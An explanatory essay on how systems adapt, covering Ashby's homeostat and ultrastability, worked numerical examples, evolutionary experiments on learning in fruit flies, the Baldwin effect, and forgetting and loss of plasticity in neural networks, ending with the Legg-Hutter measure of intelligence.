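Pain is useful to the cook because it stays the same while she learns new ways to avoid it. A machine can also keep a fixed demand while changing how it meets it, and this requires no knowledge of ovens or cloths. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out what such a machine needs and described one he had built. One of his examples was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw, or crouch and stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby wanted to explain mechanically why such changes are usually for the better.

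### Two feedback loops

Ashby uses the term "essential variable" for a quantity that must stay within limits if a system is to survive, such as an animal's body temperature or the oxygen in its blood. Behaviour is adaptive if it helps to keep the essential variables within their limits, and keeping them there is therefore a demand.

*Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning* (Capehart, 1967) quotes the fuller account in Ashby's second edition. Two feedback loops connect an animal with its surroundings. In the everyday loop, the animal senses and acts. The kitten sees the fire, moves, and sees it from its new position. The resetting loop is much slower and works only now and then. It runs from the surroundings, through the essential variables, to whatever determines how the animal reacts. The animal's way of reacting stays the same until an essential variable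 crosses one of its limits, and then keeps changing until the variable is back in range. Ashby called a system with this arrangement ultrastable.

The resetting loop registers only that something has failed, not why or what would work better, so the next way of reacting may as well be random. Ashby argued that random changes are enough if the system drops the reactions that fail and keeps the first one that works. He compared this to natural selection, though here a single animal goes through all the failures and survives them.

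He found the same pattern in an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put rats in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. A rat would jump, squeal, bite the floor and thrash about until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal.

Ashby also argued that animals must be ultrastable. If an animal behaves in one regular way and then suddenly in another, something inside it must have stayed constant, jumped to a new value and stayed constant again. This step is hard to dispute, but to conclude that the animal is ultrastable, he also had to assume that it adapts by trial and error. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an animal that works out what to change.

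### The homeostat

Ashby's machine, the homeostat, had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sent out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and this current pushed on the magnets of the other three. The connection settings determined the strength and direction of each push. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, while with others each push led to a bigger one and the magnets swung away faster and faster.

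The swing of each magnet was an essential variable, with a limit at about 45 degrees. When a magnet passed the limit, a rotary switch in its unit moved to new settings. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so nobody had chosen them to suit a particular problem.

In the simplest test, a single unit acted on itself. Ashby reversed the connection, so the current that had returned the magnet to the centre now drove it away. When the magnet passed its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

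Ashby connected two units and reversed the first unit's effect on the second by hand. The machine settled on a position that reversed the second unit's effect on the first, so the two reversals cancelled out. He compared this to a rat that has learned to turn right for food and then has to learn to turn left.

The homeostat could also cope with changes that nobody had listed beforehand. After finishing the machine, Ashby thought of joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The fibre made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that restored stability. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

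An ordinary automatic pilot has only the everyday feedback loop. If a mechanic connects it to the plane's ailerons the wrong way round, it will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will keep doing so. Ashby pointed out that a homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would trip its switches until it reached a setting that levelled the plane. The plane might crash before that happened.

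Like James's frog under the jar, the homeostat keeps a fixed end and varies its means. Its 45-degree limit never moves. If the limit moved whenever a magnet crossed it, the crossing would not trigger any other change in the machine.

### A worked example

A device that controls the temperature of a shower shows how this works in numbers. Let x be how many degrees too hot the water is. At each step, the device turns the tap by an amount that depends on x and on its own setting, s. How much a turn of the tap changes the temperature depends on the plumbing, k. Together they multiply the error by the same factor at every step:

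new x = x × (1 + ks)

Suppose k is 0.5 and s is −1. The factor is then 0.5, so an error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and is soon close to zero.

A plumber then connects the pipes the wrong way round, which changes k to −0.5. The factor becomes 1.5, so the device makes every error larger. An error of 1 degree grows to 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and then 5.06 degrees. If the device has a limit of 5 degrees, the error crosses it on the fourth step, and the device draws a new s at random, with an equal chance of +1 and −1.

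If the system draws +1, the factor is 0.5 again and the error falls to 2.53, then 1.27, then 0.63. If it draws −1, the error grows to 7.59, which is still over the limit, so it draws again. It needs two draws on average. It then works as well as before, although it has no information about pipes and has never measured k.

The error shrinks whenever ks is between −2 and 0, so the setting s must have the opposite sign to k and not be too large. With k at −0.5 and s at 5, for example, the device turns the tap in the right direction but overshoots by more each time, so an error of 1 degree becomes −1.5 and then 2.25.

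The time between trials matters too. Suppose the error has reached 12 degrees when the device finally draws +1. One step later the error is 6, still over the limit, so a device that checked at once would throw away a setting that works. Ashby therefore made the homeostat wait two or three seconds between trials. Waiting too long is also dangerous, since a bad setting does more damage the longer it lasts.

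### Many parts at once

The shower needs only two draws on average because half of its settings work. Suppose a system has 20 parts, each with an even chance of finding a working setting on each try. If all 20 must succeed on the same try, the chance is 1 in 2²⁰, so the system needs about a million tries on average. If it can set the parts one at a time, it needs an average of two tries for each, or 40 altogether. If it tries all the parts at once and keeps each setting that works, about half of the remaining parts succeed in each round, so it finishes in about six rounds.

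The homeostat has to find settings that work for all its units at once, since every unit affects every other and one bad connection can disturb them all. Ashby calculated how long an animal with the same problem would take to find one set of reactions that suited several environments. He assumed that a setting had a one-in-ten chance of suiting any one environment, and that the animal tried ten settings a second. Three environments would take about a minute and a half, and 20 would take 3.2 billion centuries.

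Capehart simulated the homeostat on a computer and found the same problem on a smaller scale. In one task, the surroundings alternated between two conditions, and the system had to find settings that suited both. With two variables, 9 of 10 runs succeeded, after an average of 1.22 changes of setting. With four variables, 6 of 10 succeeded, after an average of 6.17 changes. With seven, only 2 of 5 succeeded, after about 20 changes. In a different task with ten variables, none of the nine runs adapted before Capehart stopped them.

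These results come from a small number of runs, and they also overstate how well the method works. In all the simulations with more than two variables, Capehart gave each unit a built-in tendency to return to the centre. When he left the signs of the connections that produce this tendency to chance in four-variable systems, only 1 of 18 runs adapted. Random search therefore did much better when the designer had already excluded most of the bad settings.

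The homeostat also loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, so it has to start from scratch if the first one returns. Ashby contrasted this with a child, who can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

His answer to both problems was to make the parts partly independent, so that they interact only some of the time. A learner driver who tries to change gear may steer toward the pavement, but an experienced driver can change gear without disturbing the steering. If the parts are separate, each can keep its own successes. Learning something new also leaves an old skill intact if it changes nothing the old skill relies on.

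This works only if the task can be divided up, and often it can't. Another of Ashby's examples is chewing, where the right movement for the tongue depends on what the teeth are doing. A tongue that kept a successful movement could get bitten as soon as the jaw changed its rhythm. The estimate of six rounds holds only if a setting that works now will still work after the other parts have changed.

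Capehart dealt with forgetting differently, by adding a memory. The program stored the settings that had worked, sorted by type of situation, so that it could reuse them. But it had to be given the type of situation at the start of each experiment, whereas a living animal has to recognise for itself that an old problem has returned.

### Robots with reversed vision

Di Paolo brought Ashby's idea back to robotics in 2000 with *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, a study of simulated robots that steered towards lights. A small network of artificial neurons controlled each robot. If a neuron became too active or not active enough, its connections started to change. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots that could reach a series of lights while keeping their neurons' activity within range. The robots evolved with normal vision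 only.

He then swapped their left and right light sensors. They could no longer find the lights, and in most cases their neurons went out of range, which set off changes in the connections. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. The adult frogs with rotated eyes, by contrast, never corrected their aim.

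Bringing the neurons back into range probably tended to restore light-seeking because evolution had selected robots whose neurons stayed in range while they were reaching lights. The rule for changing connections does not refer to lights, so a robot could in principle bring its neurons back into range and then sit still in the dark.

*When can activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level dynamic properties* (Stolting and Beer, 2025) gives a reason this proxy may sometimes fail. Successful behaviour may require neurons to fire in a particular order or rhythm, and a neuron's average activity doesn't determine either. The designer also chose the essential variable. *Need is All You Need* (2022), a study of neural networks with homeostatic features, notes that earlier work of this kind implemented such features from the outside in.

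In Di Paolo's experiment, the sensors stayed reversed. Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, studied what happens when vision keeps switching between normal and reversed. Their simulated agent had only three neurons, and they swapped its sensors every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. At first it mostly turned on the spot when its vision was reversed. By the end it approached the light in both conditions, without having lost its original skill. Its neurons also stayed in range at each swap, so it no longer had to fail before switching from one way of moving to the other.

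A homeostat can stay adapted to two conditions at once only if it happens on a setting that suits both. In the agent evolved by Santos and colleagues, the network changed gradually until a single set of connections produced the right movements with both normal and reversed vision. However, they had selected for agents that failed with reversed vision in the first half of their lives and succeeded in the second. The agent is therefore good evidence that one small network can hold both skills, but weaker evidence that it could adapt to something new. Di Paolo's robots are better evidence of that, because their evolution had never included reversed vision.

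### Rewards that depend on need

A limit gives an animal only two kinds of feedback, since a variable is either within the limit or outside it. Ashby saw this as a difference between the homeostat and living things. The homeostat fails until it succeeds completely, whereas a puppy gets a little steadier on its legs each day.

Keramati and Gutkin's theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, provides finer feedback because the reward depends on how much closer the body gets to its setpoint. The berry-eater's setpoint is 100 units, so a 20-unit meal earns a reward of 20 when its level is 60. When its level is 95, the same meal takes it to 115, so its distance from the setpoint grows from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10.

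The setpoint is the same in both cases, but the value of the meal changes with the animal's need. The animal can also compare two options that would each keep it alive. If one patch supplies 5 units and another 15, a hungry animal can learn to prefer the second long before its energy reaches a dangerous level.

An animal that learned only from rewards would still be slow to respond when its needs changed. If something had always led to a bad result, the animal would avoid it and never find out that the result had become good. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They taught rats that an intensely salty solution would squirt into their mouths whenever a certain metal lever appeared. The rats hated the taste and learned to keep away from the lever.

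Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, even though no salt came with it. That much salt had always disgusted them before, so no past reward could have taught them to approach the lever.

The rats must have stored something about what the lever predicted, not just how unpleasant it had been. When they developed a new need, they could use this information without trial and error. But the experiment doesn't show that rats can revise a demand or invent a new one. The liking for salt was built in, as in other cases of sodium appetite. The rats also needed to know only that one lever was linked to one taste.

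### Models of the world

An animal that knows what its actions lead to can avoid much trial and error. Cyberneticians and AI researchers have tried to prove that a successful system must contain such knowledge. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. One of their examples was a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may come from any angle, the wind and light vary, and the hunter may be standing awkwardly. His brain is a good regulator if its response to each combination makes the shot hit.

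They proved less than the slogan suggests. They proved that, among the regulators that do as well as possible, the simplest respond in one definite way to each state of the system. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room is below 18°C does that too, but few people would say it contains a model of the house. The shower device has a slightly better claim to containing a model, because once it has settled, its s has the opposite sign to k, so anyone who looked at s could tell which way round the pipes were.

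Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They considered an agent with a fixed goal that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its surroundings. For the kind of decision they studied, an observer can work out the causal relationships in those surroundings by making such changes and recording the agent's choices. The observer's reconstruction is approximate if the choices are nearly ideal and exact if they are ideal. Suppose that sunshine makes berries both red and ripe. A red berry is then usually ripe, but dyeing a berry red doesn't ripen it. If an animal looking for ripe berries keeps choosing well when the berries grow in the shade or someone dyes them, its choices must reflect how sunshine affects colour and ripeness.

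The homeostat copes with many changes without a model of any of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about agents that do well after each change, because the homeostat performs badly while it is trying out settings. The proof also assumes an agent that has a good response to every change, and doesn't address how the agent detects that a change has happened. In the homeostat, Ashby's resetting loop detects it.

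In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment the same and varied the goal instead. They proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. Their proof uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an animal can jump onto a certain ledge 70% of the time, and it can aim either to succeed more than r times in ten attempts or to succeed at most r times. A capable animal will pick the more likely goal. It will choose "more than" when r is 3 and "at most" when r is 9, and its success rate can be estimated from the point where it switches, which is 7. Goals with more attempts give a more precise estimate. However, an agent that only pursues goals it can reach in a single step doesn't need a model.

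Both theorems concern the information that an agent's behaviour reveals, not how the agent stores it, so Block's giant lookup table would satisfy them if its entries were good enough. The 2024 result is more relevant to a fixed demand because it keeps the goal the same while the world changes. It implies that a system can keep meeting one demand nearly perfectly through many kinds of change only if its behaviour reflects how the world works. If the system can tolerate failing for a while, its behaviour can reflect much less of this.

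### Changing the environment

In the shower example, whether the error shrinks or grows depends on the product of k and s. The device can therefore fix the problem by changing s, but calling the plumber back to change k works just as well. Kirsh studied the second option in his paper on how creatures adapt their environments.

He describes a task as a network of situations, with actions leading from one to another. A creature can alter this network. A farmer who fences off a cliff removes a situation in which a sheep could make a fatal choice. Building a ladder adds an action, and building a bridge changes where walking towards the river leads.

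A creature can also leave the network as it is and make it easier to think about. Sorting jigsaw pieces by colour leaves the puzzle unchanged but shortens each search for a piece. A cook who lays out the ingredients in the order she will need them doesn't have to remember the order.

One change to the environment may help many individuals. When one animal clears a path, for example, every other animal in the valley can use it. But the benefit lasts only as long as the change does. The homeostat with the glass fibre had adapted to the fibre's constraint and became unstable when the fibre was removed. Similarly, a person who can find her way only with signposts is worse off when someone takes them down.

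### Fatal errors and unfelt needs

Trial and error works only if the system survives its errors. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) points out a puzzle about essential variables. An animal should die when an essential variable leaves its limits, so if it survives, it is hard to see in what sense the variable is essential.

In his first edition, Ashby answers that the limit that triggers a change must lie inside the limit that kills. Santos and colleagues add that some of Ashby's essential variables only signal an approaching threat, as heat on the skin does. Both answers work only if the warning comes early enough. In the shower example, suppose an error of 10 degrees would be fatal. The device draws its first new setting when the error is 5.06 degrees. If that setting is wrong, the error rises to 7.59, and if the next is wrong too,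 it reaches 11.39. The device therefore has a one in four chance of failing fatally, even though it would eventually have found a working setting.

Sometimes a system gets no warning of a danger. Ashby imagined connecting the homeostat to a powerful spring that would suddenly drag its magnets away if they passed through a certain position. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because nothing goes wrong until it gets there. He noted that animals have the same weakness and that hunters exploit it. A stalking cat keeps the scene looking peaceful until the last moment, and people who poison vermin make sure the first dose kills. An animal with a model of its surroundings may be able to predict a danger it has never experienced, but the model has to be right about that danger, and the animal can't safely check.

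The system must also sense correctly whether it is meeting the demand. Strychnine tastes extremely bitter, so animals usually spit it out, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. They go on eating it, as they do with the sweet fruit that has no calories, because nothing seems wrong.

Ashby gives a more disturbing example, from a medical report of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain but seemed otherwise healthy and normal. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked. She had never complained about it, but an X-ray showed a recent fracture and dislocation. Three months later she had the same injury in her other arm. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. Her body needed protection from injury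 as much as any other child's, but without pain she had no signal to make her move away.

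## When learning does better than built-in behaviour

A child who can feel pain learns to keep away from the stove, but she may have to burn herself first, whereas an animal born with a fear of fire avoids even the first burn. Whether learning does better than built-in behaviour depends on the environment. Wang accepts this, although he defines intelligence as a form of adaptation. In his view, instinct does better in a world that hardly changes, and neither instinct nor intelligence works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage only where things change, but not too fast or too radically.

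*Intelligence as adaptation*, a section of Wang's online book, adds that change doesn't always call for learning. A built-in response can allow for changes that are cyclical or otherwise predictable. For example, a mountain hare that grows a white coat as the days get shorter is ready even for its first winter. When changes are unpredictable, a fixed system keeps its outdated knowledge, but an adaptive system can at least try to correct its own.

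### A break-even point

A simple model helps locate the boundaries between these environments. Suppose the berry-eating animal chooses between a hillside and a valley each time it feeds, and only one of them has ripe berries. The berries stay in the same place for L choices. The next crop ripens on the hillside with probability q, regardless of where the last one ripened.

An animal with a built-in preference for the hillside is right a share q of the time. A learner guesses for the first 10 choices of each block and is always right after that. Half of its guesses are wrong, so it makes 5 mistakes per block on average:

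learner's score = 1 − 5/L

The learner therefore does better when L is greater than 5/(1 − q). If q is 0.7, the learner scores 0.75 when the berries stay put for 20 choices, which is better than the built-in preference, but only 0.5 when they stay put for 10, which is worse.

| Share of blocks with berries on the hillside (q) | Block length above which the learner wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | About 17 |
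| 0.9 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 500 |
| 1 | Never |

The last row is Wang's static world, where the learner only wastes time. His unpredictable world corresponds to blocks of a single choice. If q is 0.5, both animals are right half the time, as he would expect. But if q is 0.7, the animal that always goes to the hillside is right 70% of the time, while the learner can still only guess. A fixed response can therefore work quite well even when nobody can predict the next event, as long as the odds are steady.

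The model favours the learner in several ways. It assumes that the learner notices immediately when a block ends, whereas a real animal that had done well on the hillside would probably keep visiting it for a while. It also ignores the resources needed to grow and run a brain that can learn. If these needs lower the learner's score by 0.1, the break-even block length at q = 0.7 rises from about 17 to 25. And it treats all mistakes as equally bad, although an animal that samples unfamiliar food may swallow a poison that an animal with a fixed diet never touches.

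In one respect the model is unfair to the learner, because it makes it start each block with blind guesses. Suppose the learner instead starts on the hillside and moves to the valley only after 10 visits without berries. It then makes no mistakes when the hillside is right and 10 when it is wrong:

score = 1 − 10(1 − q)/L

With q at 0.7, this learner scores 0.7 in blocks of 10, the same as the built-in preference, and 0.85 in blocks of 20. It does better than the built-in preference in any block longer than 10, as long as the berries are sometimes in the valley. A learner with a good built-in starting point therefore does worse than the fixed response in long blocks only if learning itself carries a penalty.

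### Change between lifetimes and within them

The biologist David Stephens made a related argument in 1991. As *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises it, learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If the berries stay on the hillside for thousands of generations, natural selection can build in a preference for that hillside. If they move every day, what an animal learns on Monday is useless on Tuesday. If they move once every few generations, a young animal can't rely on an inherited preference, but what it learns stays useful for most of its life.

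Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report that theorists broadly agree that predictability and the timescale of change are important, though they mean different things by "change". Testing the idea is hard because comparing living species requires assumptions about environments that disappeared long ago. Experimental evolution avoids this problem because researchers create the environments themselves and let short-lived organisms breed in them for many generations.

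In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied two features of fruit flies' environments over 30 generations. One was the reliability of experience, or how well a fly's experience indicated the best action. The other was the fixity of the best action, or how consistently the same action was best from one generation to the next. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, reports that the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved, with some environments selecting against it.

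Whether a fly does better by learning or by following a fixed preference depends on how reliable its experience is and how often the same choice is best across generations. Suppose experience indicates the right choice 90% of the time, and the same choice is best in 60% of generations. A fly that follows its experience is then right more often than one with a fixed preference. If the percentages are reversed, the fly with the fixed preference is right more often. A changing environment is therefore not enough to make learning worthwhile, since experience may be an even worse guide than instinct.

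*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) reports a later experiment in which flies could learn from two kinds of signal. The colour or the smell of a surface could be paired with quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, and the researchers varied how reliable each pairing was. After 40 generations, flies from populations where smell had been reliable learned better about smells than colours, and the reverse was true where colour had been reliable. Selection can therefore build in a readiness to learn about particular things, which is neither a fixed response nor a general ability to learn.

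These experiments show what selection can do when people control the environment. They are weaker evidence about how learning evolved in the wild, where many things change at once.

Learning also has drawbacks unrelated to mistakes. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) cites a study in which flies that had evolved to be better learners were less successful than other flies when they had to compete for survival. Among cabbage white butterflies, the better learners lay fewer eggs.

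Learning also takes time. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulated individuals that had less time to forage the longer they spent learning. Learning still persisted under a broad range of conditions, because better choices made up for the lost time. But at first, when the networks were random, learning brought no benefit, so the learning period could shrink to zero before the networks were good enough to use it. The researchers therefore gave every individual 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations, and only then let the number evolve. The results are better evidence that selection can maintain learning than that it can produce learning from nothing.

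### Environmental complexity and its critics

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith built a general account of the mind on this kind of reasoning in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). His environmental complexity thesis is that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. He defines complexity as variety, such as the number of different conditions an organism may encounter. The variety has to matter to the organism. The berry-eater can ignore differences in the colour of pebbles, but not differences in where berries grow.

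A rigid response can be better than a flexible one even when the environment varies in ways that matter. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, which is a cat 1 time in 20 and otherwise the wind. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when a cat is there does harm equivalent to losing 100. An animal that always flees loses 1 unit per rustle. Another animal uses loudness to tell cats from wind, and is right 75% of the time for each. It stays put for a quarter of the cats, and this alone loses it an average of 1.25 units per rustle (1/20 × 1/4 × 100), so it would do better to always flee. If loudness were right 90% of the time, the average total loss from using it would fall to about 0.64 units, and the flexible response would be better.

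Some critics object that the thesis explains what is inside an organism by what is outside it, as if the environment came first. The biologist Richard Lewontin had argued that organisms partly make their own environments, by choosing where to live and altering what they find there. The berry-eater that clears rocks from its path makes its environment simpler, and an animal that spreads into new valleys makes its environment more complex. So the complexity of an environment can be partly a result of an animal's abilities as well as a cause of them. This doesn't refute the thesis, since an animal still has to cope with whatever surroundings it ends up in.

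The philosopher Kim Sterelny emphasises that much of the complexity comes from other organisms. Unlike a rockfall, a predator or rival may gain by hiding or faking the signals an animal relies on. If an animal learns to recognise cats by their rustle, selection favours quieter cats. How much learning helps then depends on an opponent that is also changing, so fixed values of L and q describe such a world poorly.

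Organisms can also cope with complexity without cognition. Burnham and colleagues describe an experiment in which some populations evolved to produce different forms at random, so some individuals were likely to suit whatever conditions came next. The thesis is compatible with this because it concerns what cognition is for and doesn't imply that complex surroundings always produce it.

### How learned behaviour can become innate

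If conditions become stable, natural selection may gradually build in what animals previously had to learn. The psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. It doesn't require an animal to pass on what it has learned. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless.

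Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, which allowed 2²⁰, or just over a million, patterns. The network was useful only if every connection was right. Because 19 correct connections were no better than none, evolution could not build on partial successes.

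Each connection had its own gene, which made the connection present, made it absent, or left it open. Each of the 1,000 organisms in the population had up to 1,000 trials to test random settings for its open connections. An organism that found the right pattern kept it, and the sooner it did so, the more offspring it was likely to have.

An organism with 10 correct genes and 10 open ones has 1,024 possible settings for its open connections, so 1,000 random trials give it about a 62% chance of finding the right one. If the other 10 genes are wrong instead of open, the organism can never succeed. Learning therefore gives an advantage to organisms that are only partly right, and selection can favour them. In the simulation, the population found the right pattern after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but never found it without learning.

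As correct genes spread, organisms had less to learn. But selection didn't replace all the open genes. With two open connections, an organism has only four settings to try, so it usually succeeds within a few trials and gains very little from another correct gene. The organisms therefore kept a mixture of built-in and learned connections, even though the right pattern never changed.

Two assumptions limit what the simulation shows. Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem in which partial solutions are worthless without learning. They acknowledge that if partial solutions are useful in nature, evolution can improve step by step and the effect matters much less. The simulation also assumes that an organism can recognise when it has found the right pattern and stop changing its settings. This ability has to exist before learning can guide evolution. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some traits that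 are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors learned to achieve.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested the relationship in fruit flies. In every generation, the flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. In some populations the researchers always bred from eggs on the orange jelly, and in others from eggs on the pineapple jelly. Half of these populations had a chance to learn, because the jelly the researchers did not breed from contained quinine for the first three hours. The researchers took the eggs for the next generation several hours later, when neither jelly contained quinine.

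The experiment ran for 47 generations, with short interruptions. Flies in the populations that could learn became better at learning, although the same jelly was right in every generation. Learning was still useful while their instinct evolved, because they started without a strong enough preference for that jelly. On a simple reading of Wang's remark, a constant environment should have favoured instinct instead.

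The chance to learn led to a stronger innate preference for pineapple, as the Baldwin effect would predict, but to a weaker one for orange. A plausible reason for the weaker preference is that a fly that learns to avoid the wrong jelly lays its eggs in the right place whatever preference it inherited, so selection has less effect on the genes behind the preference. Learning can therefore speed up or slow down the evolution of instinct, and nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which. The results come from fewer populations than Mery and Kawecki had planned, because an accidental insecticide poisoning killed 14 of the 39 remaining ones partway through.

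### Networks that forget, and networks that stop learning

The ability to keep learning has a drawback in artificial neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights, and usually uses the same weights for many tasks. Training it on a new task changes those weights, which can ruin its performance on an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Ashby's homeostat had a similar weakness.

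A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, demonstrated this loss of plasticity, and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks, one after another, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler network with no hidden layers. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network had lost nearly a third of its advantage over chance.

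The network did poorly on the 2,000th task because its long history of learning had made it a worse learner than it was at the start. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, since each task was new. Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but repeatedly resets a few of its least-used units to new random values. In their experiments, these resets kept the network plastic and prevented the decline.

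Other researchers looked for a design that wouldn't need resetting. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) starts from the observation that linear networks, whose outputs change in proportion to their inputs, don't lose plasticity but can represent only simple relationships. Its method passes each signal through both a sine and a cosine. Wherever one curve is too flat to help much with training, the other is nearly a straight line. The network can then represent complicated relationships while keeping some of a linear network's trainability.

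Researchers still disagree about why networks lose plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites some work that attributes the loss to units that have stopped responding and other work that attributes it to changes in curvature. Curvature is how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. If the error is almost flat in most directions, training has little information about how to adjust the weights. *Spectral collapse drives loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2025 paper that the 2026 paper cites, attributes the loss to the disappearance of directions with useful curvature. These accounts may describe the same decline at different levels, since a unit that never responds also leaves the error flat.

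Researchers have made progress against forgetting in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. When training could change all the weights, the model's score fell by 89%. When training changed only a small set of memory entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text, it learned the facts equally well and its score fell by 11%. This is close to Ashby's solution, which was to keep the parts of a system partly independent.

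How a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared models that imitated supplied answers with models that tried their own answers and were rewarded for good ones. Both could learn a new task equally well, but those that learned from rewards forgot less of what they already knew. Models forgot more when training moved their answers on the new task further from their original ones, and learning from rewards tended to produce solutions close to what the model already did.

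These results make forgetting look more like an engineering problem than an unavoidable consequence of learning. But the remedies restrict which weights can change or how far the model's behaviour can shift. So a system that learns a great deal still needs some way to protect the abilities it already has.

### When a fixed system is the better design

An airbag has to work in the first crash. If it had to learn when to inflate, its mistakes could injure passengers. The physics of a collision doesn't change, so engineers can work out the right response beforehand and build it in. In the model, q is close to 1, and the airbag will probably never have to make a second choice.

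Even where conditions change, a designer may prefer a system that doesn't learn while people are using it. Tests of a fixed program apply to the same program people use. A program that keeps learning may lose an ability it had when it passed its tests, or pick up a bad habit from unusual users. The makers of a fixed program can instead collect evidence of its failures, train a new version and test it before release. The product then adapts over the years, much as the cockroach population did, except that people choose the changes. Each fixed version may also adjust to what it encounters within a task without changing its weights.

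This makes adaptability a poor measure of how good a system is. Wang can accept this because he separates intelligence from performance. It is harder to accept for someone who values intelligence because it leads to success. On that view, a designer who replaces a learner with a reliable built-in response has improved the system, and it would be odd to say she has made it less intelligent. We should therefore separate the claim that an intelligent system must be able to revise its means from the claim that revising them is always worthwhile.

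A system can also learn for a while and then stop. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, 4,000 simulated foragers chose among eight kinds of food whose average value they had to discover. They evolved to stop paying attention once their choices were consistent enough, and then kept choosing by habit. After 500 choices, the values changed and a reliable cue signalled the new environment, so the foragers started exploring again.

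Such a forager avoids the effort of learning when it has little left to learn, but it relies on the cue remaining accurate. If a fruit without calories replaced one that looked and tasted the same, a berry-eater that had stopped checking could keep choosing it out of habit long after a more attentive animal had noticed that it was losing weight.

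## How adaptability is measured in machines

Researchers test how adaptable machines are by putting them in conditions they have not met before. Foragers have to be tested in much the same way, because one that still checks its food and one that has stopped checking behave alike until the food changes. Researchers also have to decide which conditions to use and whether to give a machine credit for what it knew before the test.

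### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. It covers every environment that a computer program can simulate:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

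Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. An all-rounder that gets 0.6 in each scores slightly more, 0.6 × 7/8, or 0.525. If it got only 0.5 in each, it would score about 0.44, less than the specialist. The specialist does well because its one environment carries more than half the total weight. A specialist in the most complex environment would score only 0.125. Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep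 Blue to score very low for this reason, since chess is fairly complex and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

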